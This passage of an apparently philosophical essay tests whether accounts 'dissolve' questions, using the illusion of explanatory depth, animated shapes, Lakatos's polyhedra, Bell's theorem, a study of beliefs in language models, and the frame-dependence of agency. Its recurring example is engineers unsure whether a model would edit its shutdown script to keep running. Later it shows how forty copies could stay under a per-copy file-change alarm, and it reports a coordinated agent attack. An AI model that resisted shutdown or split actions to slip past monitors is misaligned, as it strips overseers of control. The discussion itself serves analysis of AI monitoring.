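Chalmers prefers the reply that consciousness plays some causal role in the processes that neuroscientists describe in other terms. He admits that it is far from clear how this would work, and that he is somewhat uncomfortable with the reply. The structure of those processes seems to explain nearly everything people say about consciousness. That makes it look like a lucky coincidence that what they say is true.

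The table example shows why the second test is not enough. True beliefs have causes too, and good questions seem pressing for reasons a psychologist could describe. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that every main position on the hard problem can explain why people are puzzled, and that nobody has a way to decide which explanation is correct. A dualist, for example, can say that people report a gap between mind and brain because there is one.

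The test is still necessary because, if an account does not explain why people found a question pressing, they may have been responding to something the account leaves out. This is why Nagel's objection has force. The worry about other minds suggests that people mean more by "pain" than a cause of wincing.

One test of how much an explanation establishes is whether it would work equally well if the disputed thing were real. The chess program has to treat all three moves as playable whether its choice is determined or a random number generator breaks ties between equally good moves. If human planning is similar, the feeling of having several options is not evidence for or against determinism, so whether determinism is true remains a question for physicists.

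### Feeling finished

Yudkowsky takes lingering doubt as a bad sign, and he says that people who have really dissolved a question will know it, just as people who are awake know they are awake. But he warns that feeling finished doesn't prove a question has been dissolved, because someone with only a satisfying refutation may feel finished too, much as dreamers don't know they are dreaming.

The feeling of understanding is especially unreliable when people judge how well they know a mechanism. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations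 of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their scores were lower than at the start. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Other researchers have since found the illusion in both novices and experts. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, also found it in children, testing 48 in each of three school grades, the youngest in kindergarten. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, showed that trying to explain one thing also exposes the illusion about an unrelated thing, so part of the effect may be a general loss of confidence. The evidence is weaker for the more ambitious claim that people take less extreme political positions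 after trying to explain the policies they support. One group reported this effect, but according to Humiston, in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, others have not replicated it consistently.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker. They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. Readers of philosophy can make a similar mistake. Someone who can use the phrase "goals are just patterns of behaviour" correctly in conversation may think they understand how the patterns arise. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another cause: people think they know what they could easily look up. Merely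 hearing that a well-known essay has dissolved the question of free will might make some readers feel that they understand how.

Readers can therefore also use Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to check their feeling that an account has dissolved a question. They can put the account away, write out from memory the steps by which the confusion arises, and see whether any are missing. This checks only whether they have understood the account, since people can also write out a false explanation fluently.

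The feeling can also be wrong in the other direction. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other. The lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and read an explanation. Yudkowsky's own sketch of the network gives some reason to expect that the sense of a question could persist too, although he could reply that these people have no question left about which line is longer. Learning how the central unit works does not disconnect it, so it may go on hovering between on and off.

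A better standard is that the account should predict which feelings will remain once people understand it. If the visual system estimates length without using people's beliefs about the lines, the lines should still look unequal to people who know they are equal, and they do. If a question seemed pressing only because nobody had pointed out an ambiguity, it should seem less pressing once people have seen the ambiguity. If careful readers still find it pressing, that explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

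### Shapes that seem to want things

People ask "does it really want that?" about some very simple objects. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. They animated cardboard cutouts by moving them slightly between exposures.

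They showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she ended up calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the actions of living beings, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

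Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 viewers, to treat the shapes as people. Their answers show how much viewers agree, though not that anyone does this spontaneously. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive" or "bully", and 33 said that the disc went into the house because it was frightened or wanted protection. A third group, of 44, had similar instructions but saw the film backwards. Forty-two of them described human actions, but their stories differed much more than the second group's.

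Some of these descriptions depended on simple cues. The large triangle seemed to hit the small one when the large one moved up quickly and stopped, and the small one set off in the same direction at the moment of contact. When shapes moved one behind another without touching, viewers saw a chase if they thought the shape behind was responsible for the movement, and saw one shape leading if they thought the shape in front was responsible. In the backwards film, where the large triangle was in front, four viewers said the others were chasing it and five said it was leading them. Viewers also had to infer motives from the surrounding events. Most thought the disc was hiding when it entered the house, because the triangles were fighting at the time.

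Heider and Simmel showed that people see purposes in moving shapes and identified some of the cues. They also suggested that this is useful because, once people attribute movements to a character with lasting motives, events no longer seem to follow one another at random. But they said their experiments could not show what processes produce this result, and Yudkowsky would want those processes explained.

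Later work has confirmed the basic finding. In *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, researchers made 32 new animations, and their 66 participants again described the shapes in social terms without prompting, though how much they did so varied by person and by video. Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features influence how people perceive such displays socially, and that each person responds in their own consistent way.

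These experiments help to explain why people ask whether a model wants to keep running. If the engineers see it retry a failed command, look for another route and then change a file permission, they may get much the same impression as the students who saw a triangle trying to get out of a house. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these studies was reading a model's output. If it is right, the engineers would get the impression whether or not the model had a goal, so the impression is not strong evidence that it has one.

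But people also see purposes in the movements of other people, who really have them. We know the triangle had none because we know how Heider and Simmel made the film. They had fixed every position before anyone watched it, so the triangle would still have pushed at the first door if someone had cut a second one in the rectangle. The engineers don't know whether their model would switch to another method if one became available, and they need to find out before they let it edit the shutdown script.

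## Checking the account on cases it was not built for

An account can settle every prediction on the list and explain why people asked the question, yet work only for the examples its proponents had in mind. Suppose someone explains the number of regions that overlapping circles make on a sheet of paper by saying that each new circle cuts every existing region in two. This supplies a mechanism and gives the correct maximum for one, two and three circles (2, 4 and 8 regions), but four circles make at most 14 regions, not 16. The fourth circle can cross each of the other three at most twice. Those six crossings divide it into six arcs, and each arc splits one region, which adds 6 to the previous 8.

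People usually form an account by adjusting it until it fits a few examples. The fit is then only weak evidence for the account, because other accounts fit the same examples. For instance, 2ⁿ and n² − n + 2 both give 2, 4 and 8 as the largest number of regions that one, two and three circles can divide a plane into, but only the second formula is correct for four or more circles. An account of agency worked out from people and stones would have the same weakness, since nearly every account of agency distinguishes the two.

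The third test therefore uses new cases:

1. State the account's scope, meaning the cases it is supposed to cover.
2. Within that scope, choose cases that lack the feature the account relies on.
3. Write down the account's verdict on each case before finding out whether it is right.
4. Count the exceptions that anyone adds afterwards.

The doubling account was meant to cover any number of circles, and it assumes that each new circle passes through every existing region. Drawing a fourth circle tests that assumption. The fourth circle can't reach all eight regions, so the account's figure of 16 regions is too high. Drawing three circles a hundred more times, in different sizes, would not have revealed this. Claiming now that the account was only ever meant for up to three circles would count as one exception. Similarly, a bottle cap is a useful test case for definitions of optimization that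 rely on a search, because it keeps the water in without searching for a way to do it.

An account meant to dissolve a question also implies what people will still have to find out in a new case. The falling tree produces vibrations that nobody hears. Tinnitus is usually the reverse, since the sufferer hears ringing although nothing outside the ear is vibrating. If people argue about the tree because "sound" has two meanings, they might also argue about whether the ringing is a sound, but they should have nothing left to discover once they know that the sufferer hears it and that nothing outside the ear is vibrating. That seems right. A rival account, that people argue about the tree only because nobody was there to check, fits the original example just as well but fails for tinnitus, because the sufferer is there.

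### Monster-barring

*Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) shows what happens when somebody never admits to making an exception. It is a conversation in an imaginary classroom, with footnotes that trace the pupils' arguments to real mathematicians. The class is studying polyhedra, solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that V − E + F = 2 for a polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

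The teacher offers a proof that treats the polyhedron as hollow and made of thin rubber. We cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard, which leaves V − E + F = 1 if the formula was true of the whole polyhedron. We then draw diagonals until every face is a triangle, and remove the triangles one at a time. Neither step changes the total, and the last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A pupil called Delta is convinced that the formula now holds for every polyhedron. The others bring in shapes for which it fails, and each time Delta adds a requirement that the shape doesn't meet.

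| Counterexample | V − E + F | Delta's new requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | A polyhedron is a surface, so this is really two of them |
| Two tetrahedra that share an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Exactly two faces meet at every edge |
| An "urchin" with 12 star-shaped faces | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | The edges of a face touch only at its corners |
| A picture frame | 0 | Through any point in space, some plane cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon |
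| A cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | Every edge has two corners |

Delta insists that he is only spelling out what he always meant. Another pupil, Alpha, asks why he doesn't simply define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, since nobody would then need to investigate the subject further. (Richard Baltzer, a real mathematician, came close to this in 1860, when he proposed a separate name for the "non-genuine" polyhedra.) Alpha complains that Delta "dissolves real problems, instead of solving them". Alpha means this as an insult, but Delta has in fact dismissed the problem, because he hasn't explained any confusion. Someone holding a picture frame still doesn't know how the numbers of its corners, edges and faces are related.

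The teacher calls this method monster-barring and says it can get rid of any counterexample by a redefinition that is sometimes deft but always ad hoc.

Rejecting a counterexample is sometimes reasonable. As Delta points out, a pregnant woman does not refute the thesis that human beings have one head. His first requirement also suited mathematicians who were interested in surfaces anyway. His requirement about planes is harder to defend. Ernest de Jonquières proposed it in 1890 to exclude the picture frame, and Lakatos wonders in a footnote whether he noticed that it also excludes some dented but otherwise ordinary polyhedra.

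Simon Lhuilier, who published the hollow cube in 1812–13, got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, where he had seen opaque crystals enclosed in transparent ones. This counts against Delta's other complaint, that his classmates invent monsters just to embarrass their elders.

Exception-barring and lemma-incorporation are more honest responses. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) lists both alongside monster-barring as strategies from Lakatos. Someone who uses exception-barring admits that the picture frame is a polyhedron and restricts the formula, for example to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. Someone who uses lemma-incorporation restricts the formula to polyhedra for which every step of the proof works. They can then check whether an unfamiliar solid would lie flat after losing a face, which gives them a reason to include or exclude it before counting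 anything.

### Pauli's angels and Bell's theorem

Physicists once dismissed a question that later turned out to have testable consequences. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics does not describe the world completely. They considered two particles that are far apart but correlated, so that a physicist who measures the position or momentum of one can predict the same property of the other with certainty. Einstein thought that measuring one particle could not create a property in the other, so the distant particle must have had both properties all along. Quantum mechanics never assigns a particle both at once, and nobody can measure both at once.

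Wolfgang Pauli thought this question was not worth asking. In a 1954 letter to Max Born, quoted in Mermin's *Is the Moon there when nobody looks?* (1985), he wrote that people should no more rack their brains over whether something they can't know anything about exists than over how many angels can sit on the point of a needle. He thought Einstein's questions were always of this kind.

Ten years later Bell (1964), in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox*, showed that Einstein's idea conflicts with the statistics that quantum mechanics predicts. Mermin explains why with a simplified experiment. A source sends one particle to each of two distant detectors. Each detector has a switch with three settings and flashes red or green when a particle arrives. The experimenter sets both switches at random on every run, and two patterns emerge:

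- Whenever the switches have the same setting, the detectors flash the same colour.
- Over all runs together, they flash the same colour half the time.

The first pattern has an easy explanation in Einstein's spirit. Both particles leave the source with the same instructions, such as red for setting 1, red for setting 2 and green for setting 3. Each particle meets only one setting, so an experimenter can learn at most two of the three instructions from a pair. Any instruction left unread is the sort of thing Pauli thought nobody should worry about.

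But the instructions affect how often the colours match. The two switches have nine equally likely combinations of settings. With the instructions red, red, green, the colours match when the settings are equal (three combinations) and when one switch is on 1 and the other on 2 (two more), so they match in 5/9 of runs. Any other set with two entries of one colour and one of the other gives the same fraction, and a set with only one colour gives a match every time. So if the particles carry instructions, the colours must match in at least 5/9 of all runs, however the source mixes the sets, but in the second pattern they match in only half.

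Alain Aspect and his colleagues at Orsay did the real experiment in the early 1980s by measuring the polarization of pairs of photons. When they measured the two photons at 120 degrees to each other, which corresponds to different switch settings, the results matched a quarter of the time, as quantum mechanics predicts. If the photons carried instructions, the results would match at least a third of the time, because even red, red, green gives a match in two of the six combinations of different settings.

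The Orsay group concentrated on a variant with different angles. In the usual form of that variant, each detector has two settings, and physicists score a run +1 if the results match and −1 if they don't. They average the scores for each of the four pairs of settings, add three of the averages and subtract the fourth. If the particles carry instructions from the source, the total can't exceed 2, but quantum mechanics allows it to reach 2√2, about 2.83.

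These experiments ruled out the idea that each particle sets out with a result for every possible setting and gives that result whatever anyone does at the other detector. They did not settle what a particle is like when nobody measures it. According to *The 1964 paper of John Bell* (2024), Bell ruled out all local hidden-variable theories, which add unobserved properties and don't let a measurement in one place affect results in another. A theory that allows such influence can still have hidden properties.

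Physicists also disagree about whether the influence is real. The science journalist Dan Garisto writes that experiments ruled out locality too. According to Mermin, an orthodox physicist would say that nothing changes at the distant particle except our knowledge of it. Mermin finds this reassuring but doubts that it stops people wondering why the colours match. Elsewhere he concludes that Pauli and Einstein were both wrong, because Einstein's questions have answers, though not the ones he expected. Mermin adds that the moon is demonstrably not there when nobody looks. That claim goes far beyond what the experiments showed about photons.

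Einstein's explanation and Pauli's dismissal both failed outside the cases they were built for. The instructions work perfectly for runs with equal settings, so repeating those runs would never have revealed the problem. Bell found it by considering unequal settings. Pauli was right that nobody can read all the instructions, but wrong to infer that nobody could find out whether they exist.

According to the American Physical Society article *John Stewart Bell Quietly Rings in New Era of Quantum Theory*, Bell's paper gathered fewer than a dozen citations in its first six years, and many of the physicists who did hear of it dismissed its implications. Richard Feynman was more careful. In a 1982 remark that Mermin quotes, he said he could not define the real problem and therefore suspected there was none, but wasn't sure.

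One example cannot show how often dismissed questions come back, and people remember this one because its question did. But it does show that "no observation could bear on this" is a much stronger claim than "nobody has thought of such an observation yet", and in 1954 Pauli had grounds only for the weaker claim.

### Do beliefs predict what language models decide?

People who take the intentional stance toward a language model hope the beliefs they ascribe to it will predict what it does. They can easily find a belief that fits an answer they have already seen. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder tested whether such beliefs also predict answers they had set aside.

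They used three domains with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model reads a patient's medical and personal details and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and judges which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

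For every case, Smolin and Wilder gave the model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 came in four matched sets of three. One set went like this:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
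- Decide whether to accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy patient.

Someone who maximizes expected value should say yes to all three at the same threshold. The bet, for instance, is worth taking when 4p − (1 − p) is above zero, that is, when the probability p is above 1/5.

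Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 answers. It runs from 0 to 1 and represents how strongly the model believes that the event is true. In the version they used to predict new kinds of decision, the chance that the model says yes is given by

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and τ is the threshold that the prompt implies, 0.2 in the example above. The number β measures how sharply the model switches from no to yes around the threshold, and α measures any general leaning toward one answer. For example, if α is 0 and β is 2, the model would recommend screening 16 per cent of the time at z = 0.1, half the time at z = 0.2, and about 94 per cent of the time at z = 0.5.

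The formula's simplicity matters because a researcher who can choose any rule for getting from z to the answers can make one number fit any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder ruled this out by requiring the chance of a yes to rise with z. They also tried a more flexible curve and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

In their first test, they held back a fifth of the cases. For each of these, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the less capable ones much lower.

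The harder tests are closer to the procedure for new cases. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three kinds of matched prompt, for example thresholds and costs, and used it to predict answers to the third, bets. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted answers in the remaining one. Finally, they combined the two tests, predicting answers for a kind of decision and a domain that they had both left out of the fitting. They still had to infer z for each new case from some of the model's other answers about it. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the answers. For the less capable models, the predictions were clearly worse than in the first test.

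A bet is a good new case because its prompt doesn't mention a probability. A model that had only learned to compare its stated percentage with one in the prompt would have nothing to compare it with. Weaker models often had a higher probability threshold for accepting a bet than for making the equivalent decision in another form. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder plotted the thresholds.

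Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not ones held as probabilities. Elsewhere in the paper they write that early models are not necessarily worth viewing as believers. The first suggestion may be right, but they made it after seeing the results, so someone would have to test it on further cases.

It is also unclear whether the belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. In a separate experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder had each model write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked it repeatedly for a probability after each passage. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the passages. The same model can therefore hold different beliefs about one patient in two conversations, and an observer generally predicts better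 with answers from the same conversation.

All of these decisions have two possible states, such as disease or no disease, and the model makes each one in a single step. The experiment is also about beliefs rather than goals. Most of the prompts told the model what to aim for, by giving it a threshold, a payoff or a cost, so its answers show how well it pursues an objective it is given but not whether it has any of its own. The paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that z is really a belief. That sceptic would, however, have to give up the claim that ascribing beliefs is useless for predicting what capable models decide.

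### Narrowing the scope

A defender might object that every account fails somewhere. Delta makes the same complaint when he says that monsters could falsify any theorem in the world. If one strange case were enough to reject an account, no account would pass, and critics could win just by inventing such cases.

The procedure starts with the scope because a case outside it doesn't count against the account. Someone who claims from the start that Euler's formula holds for convex polyhedra can ignore the picture frame, which isn't convex. If the proponents don't state a scope, it is fair to assume that the account covers whatever the people who asked the question wanted to know about.

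Proponents may also narrow an account's scope after it fails, but they should report the loss by stating what the account covered before, which case it failed on and what it covers now. How much is lost depends on what people wanted the account for. Going from all polyhedra to convex ones matters little to someone who works with cubes and pyramids, but a great deal to Lhuilier, who wanted to understand his friend's crystals. Going from any number of circles to at most three removes the doubling account's error but leaves it covering almost no cases.

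The number of excluded cases matters less than the number of separate reasons for excluding them. Neither the hollow cube nor the picture frame can be flattened after a face is removed, so someone using lemma-incorporation excludes both for one reason, taken from the proof. Delta needed a new requirement for each, and he could not predict which shape would be the next counterexample.

Proponents can also avoid failure by claiming very little. This is not dishonest, but the list of predictions and choices from the first test will show how much they have left open. Suppose the engineers worried about their shutdown script read Smolin and Wilder and decide to ascribe beliefs to their model. They now have some reason to expect that its stated probabilities will predict its simple yes-or-no decisions. But whether it will interfere with a shutdown depends on what it does over many steps, with objectives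 that may not be in the prompt. The experiment did not test this, so the question stays on their list.

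## Whether a system is an agent: testing the claim that it depends on the frame

The engineers in the earlier examples talk about "the model" without saying what they mean by it. It might be a file of learned numbers, that file together with the program that carries out its commands, or forty copies working on one task. Whether it is an agent may depend on which of these they mean. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) claim more generally that anyone who measures a system's agency does so relative to a reference frame, a set of prior choices. If they are right, two people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may only have chosen different frames. A reader could easily conclude that this dissolves the question, though Abel and colleagues don't say so.

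### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and colleagues take their conditions largely from a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and two co-authors. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. A system that fails any of these is not an agent. Each condition requires the observer to choose something, as a thermostat shows:

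| Condition | What the observer chooses | Two options for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What lies inside the system | The box on the wall, or the box and the heater |
| Source of action | Which variables go into a causal model | The thermostat alone, or the thermostat and its designers |
| Goal | What makes a goal meaningful | Any goal that fits its behaviour, or only one that helps to predict it |
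| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | Switching the heater on and off, or only a change in the rule for doing so |

Abel and colleagues use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick to argue that the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on the frame. The stick counts as part of the person for some activities and as part of the surroundings for others.

The source of an action can be equally unclear. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, though one could say the wall performs the action of falling. A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. To justify treating the wall and the bird differently, an observer needs a causal model, and somebody has to decide what goes into it.

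A system's behaviour alone fits many goals, some of them silly. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer therefore needs some principle for ignoring the silly goals.

A chess program that always makes the same move in the same position adapts if any response to the board counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its way of playing counts.

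These arguments show that an observer has to choose a frame. Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that the choices involved are arbitrary. The numbers someone gets when measuring two rods depend on whether they use inches or centimetres, but the same rod is longer either way. To show that agency depends on the frame in a way that matters, one needs an example of a system that is an agent in one reasonable frame and not in another.

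### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) supplies such cases, along with an experiment for finding agents. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would set another price if its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider.

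Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3.

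The experimenters can then do the following:

1. Move the cheese, so that it is on the right only one time in ten. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that learns this starts going left.
2. Put the cheese back and make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three times in four. It should again choose left, because it will usually end up on the right.
3. Make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, then change the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

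The mouse has to be able to learn about each change, for example over repeated trials. If the experimenters moved the cheese once, without warning, a mouse that had learned to go right would still go right, and the result wouldn't show whether it was an agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and the goals behind them under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally, which real mice and programs will only come close to doing.

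Whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so that switching it on makes a cold room colder. The thermostat keeps switching it on, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy usually would not change by itself.

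Leaving something out of the model can also change the result. Imagine three people who study how a company makes a thermometer:

- The first considers the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. The blueprint comes out as the decision and correct readings as the goal.
- The second ignores the blueprint. The thermometer now comes out as the decision.
- The third includes the blueprint but ignores the readings. The thermometer comes out as the goal.

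None of them has made a mistake, and Kenton and colleagues themselves describe the choice of variables as a frame.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects to a more worrying kind of dependence. The procedure distinguishes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position on one trial, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is in general. One can write essentially the same causal model with or without separate mechanism variables, but the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. Dropping these variables only changes the notation, unlike ignoring the blueprint, which leaves a smaller system to study. Kenton and colleagues could answer that the distinction has a practical meaning, since the mouse can learn about a lasting change to the ice but not about a single unexpected slip. Still, the objection weakens Abel and colleagues' argument that agency depends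 on the frame. They base it partly on how the procedure's results depend on the choice of variables, and some of that dependence may be a fault in the procedure.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) looks for the source of an action in laws specific to the agent, and treats this as more promising than relying on an observer's interpretation. But these laws apply to a coarse-grained description of the system, which leaves out fine detail. The observer still has to choose the level of description unless something about the system determines which level is right.

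### What the engineers still have to decide

The first test assumes that Abel and colleagues are right about everything. The dispute about the thermostat then goes away, because one person meant the box and the other meant the box with its designers. Both can agree about what each system would do if someone swapped the heater for a cooler, so they have nothing left to find out.

The engineers, however, still have to answer both shutdown questions, and now they must also choose a frame before they can decide what to monitor. Abel and colleagues write that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and they leave comparing them to further research.

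The choice of what to monitor shows how much can depend on the boundary:

| What the engineers monitor | What they record | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The text it produces | A harmless-looking command that runs a destructive script |
| The model with its tools | Its text, and every change it makes to files and settings | A plan divided among several copies |
| The group of copies | All of this, plus messages between copies and their combined effects | One misbehaving copy among many ordinary ones |

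Suppose an alarm sounds when any copy changes more than ten configuration files. Forty copies that change five files each won't set it off, although together they change 200. The engineers could count changes for the whole group instead, but they would have to raise the limit, perhaps to 150, to allow for ordinary work. One copy could then change fifty files unnoticed on a quiet day. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together in an attack on another company.

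Drawing an agent's boundary badly can also lead to a wrong safety analysis. Kenton and colleagues discuss a program with two parts, an "actor" that chooses the action with the highest rating and a "critic" that learns to rate actions by predicting their rewards. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the program as a whole doesn't try to influence the reward, since the critic only tries to predict it. The analyst can avoid this mistake by treating the two parts as two agents and studying their joint influence, or by treating the whole program as one agent. So even if several frames are legitimate, some lead to a wrong answer to the analyst's question.

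Kenton and colleagues' procedure is less helpful with cooperating copies, because it merges agents that have the same goal. In their example, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are, and the procedure treats the two as one agent. They consider this an error and hope to fix it. The merging might not matter to engineers who want to monitor a group with a common goal, but it would be a problem if they needed to know which copy to switch off.

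The boundary between an agent and its environment can also move. Researchers at MIRI use "embedded agency" for the situation of an agent that is part of the world it acts on. AlphaGo receives board positions and returns moves, and no legal move changes the program. But a model that can edit the code that runs it, or start new copies of itself, can change what lies on each side of the boundary, so a monitor that covered the whole system at first may later cover only part of it.

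Abel and colleagues do mention one possible principle, derived from Dennett's intentional stance, which is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains what happens. The engineers could try this by building a monitor for each boundary and comparing the monitors on records they had set aside. They might well find that the best frame varies with the prediction. A single copy could be the best unit for predicting whether it will answer a question correctly, and the group for predicting whether a job will finish overnight. The principle would then give them a frame for each item on their list, but no general answer about what the agent is.

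### What relativity has that agency lacks

Physicists also use reference frames, and relativity shows how much we can settle by explaining how something depends on the frame. Abel and colleagues do not draw this comparison.

Suppose one observer finds that two flashes of light are 5 seconds and 4 light-seconds apart. (A light-second is the distance light travels in a second.) A second observer moves at 0.6 of the speed of light in the direction from the first flash to the second. For an observer who moves at a fraction v of light speed, the time t and distance x become

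t′ = (t − vx) / √(1 − v²)

x′ = (x − vt) / √(1 − v²)

With v = 0.6, the square root is 0.8, so the second observer gets (5 − 2.4)/0.8 = 3.25 seconds and (4 − 3)/0.8 = 1.25 light-seconds. The two observers disagree about time and distance, but each can calculate the other's results. They agree about the interval, √(t² − x²), which is √(25 − 16) = 3 for the first and √(10.5625 − 1.5625) = 3 for the second.

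Because relativity has a rule for converting results between frames and an invariant (a quantity that is the same in every frame), nobody has to ask which observer is right about the time.

For agency, Kenton and colleagues offer a small part of a conversion rule. If a modeller leaves out a system's goal, the variables that directly cause it will look like goals instead. If the modeller leaves out a decision, the variables it directly affects will look like decisions. This explains all three thermometer results, but it only covers omissions, and they leave a general treatment of omitting or merging variables to future work.

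*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) avoids the need for a rule by making every choice explicit, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and comparing systems only under the same choices. This prevents two teams from contradicting each other by accident, but teams that have already chosen differently have no way to translate their results into each other's terms.

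*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) studies where to draw the line between a program and its environment in reinforcement learning. Programs that play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it. An observer can count the shrinking as part of the program or part of the game. This choice doesn't change how the program behaves, so its behaviour is a possible invariant. But the choice does change several quantities that theorists use to analyse the program, including the best possible policy and the score that policy would achieve.

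Suppose a program guesses simulated coin tosses and scores 1 for each correct guess. If the observer draws the boundary so that the state of the random number generator counts as an input, the best possible policy guesses right every time and averages 1. If only the picture on the screen counts as an input, no policy can average more than 0.5.

Jiang gives an example in which the boundary changes a mathematical guarantee. A program faces two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. It can't tell them apart, has only one action, and predicts a reward of 0.5 every time. If the observer treats them as two states, each prediction is off by 0.5, the average squared error is 0.25, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. If the observer treats them as one state with a random reward, the prediction equals the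 expected reward, so the error is zero and the theorem guarantees at least 0.5. The program earns 0.5 on average in both cases.

That average is Jiang's invariant. For any fixed policy and starting conditions, the expected total reward doesn't depend on the boundary, because one can estimate it by running the program many times and averaging. Similarly, the engineers can run their whole system in a simulation and count how often the shutdown script changes. People who disagree about where the agent ends will still get the same count.

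The count doesn't measure agency by itself. A crude program that always overwrites the script could have the same count as a system that overwrites it to keep running. The engineers could tell the two apart by changing the consequences, as with the mouse. For example, they could make the script irrelevant to shutdown and count again. These counts don't depend on the boundary either, as long as everyone makes the same physical change to the same equipment. A full set of them could therefore serve the same purpose as the interval, though none of these papers proposes this. The label "agent" would then add nothing to the engineers' predictions, but they would still have to decide which changes to test.

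### Why people expect one answer

Abel and colleagues say little that bears on the second test. They show that the question needs a frame, but they don't explain why people feel it has an answer without one.

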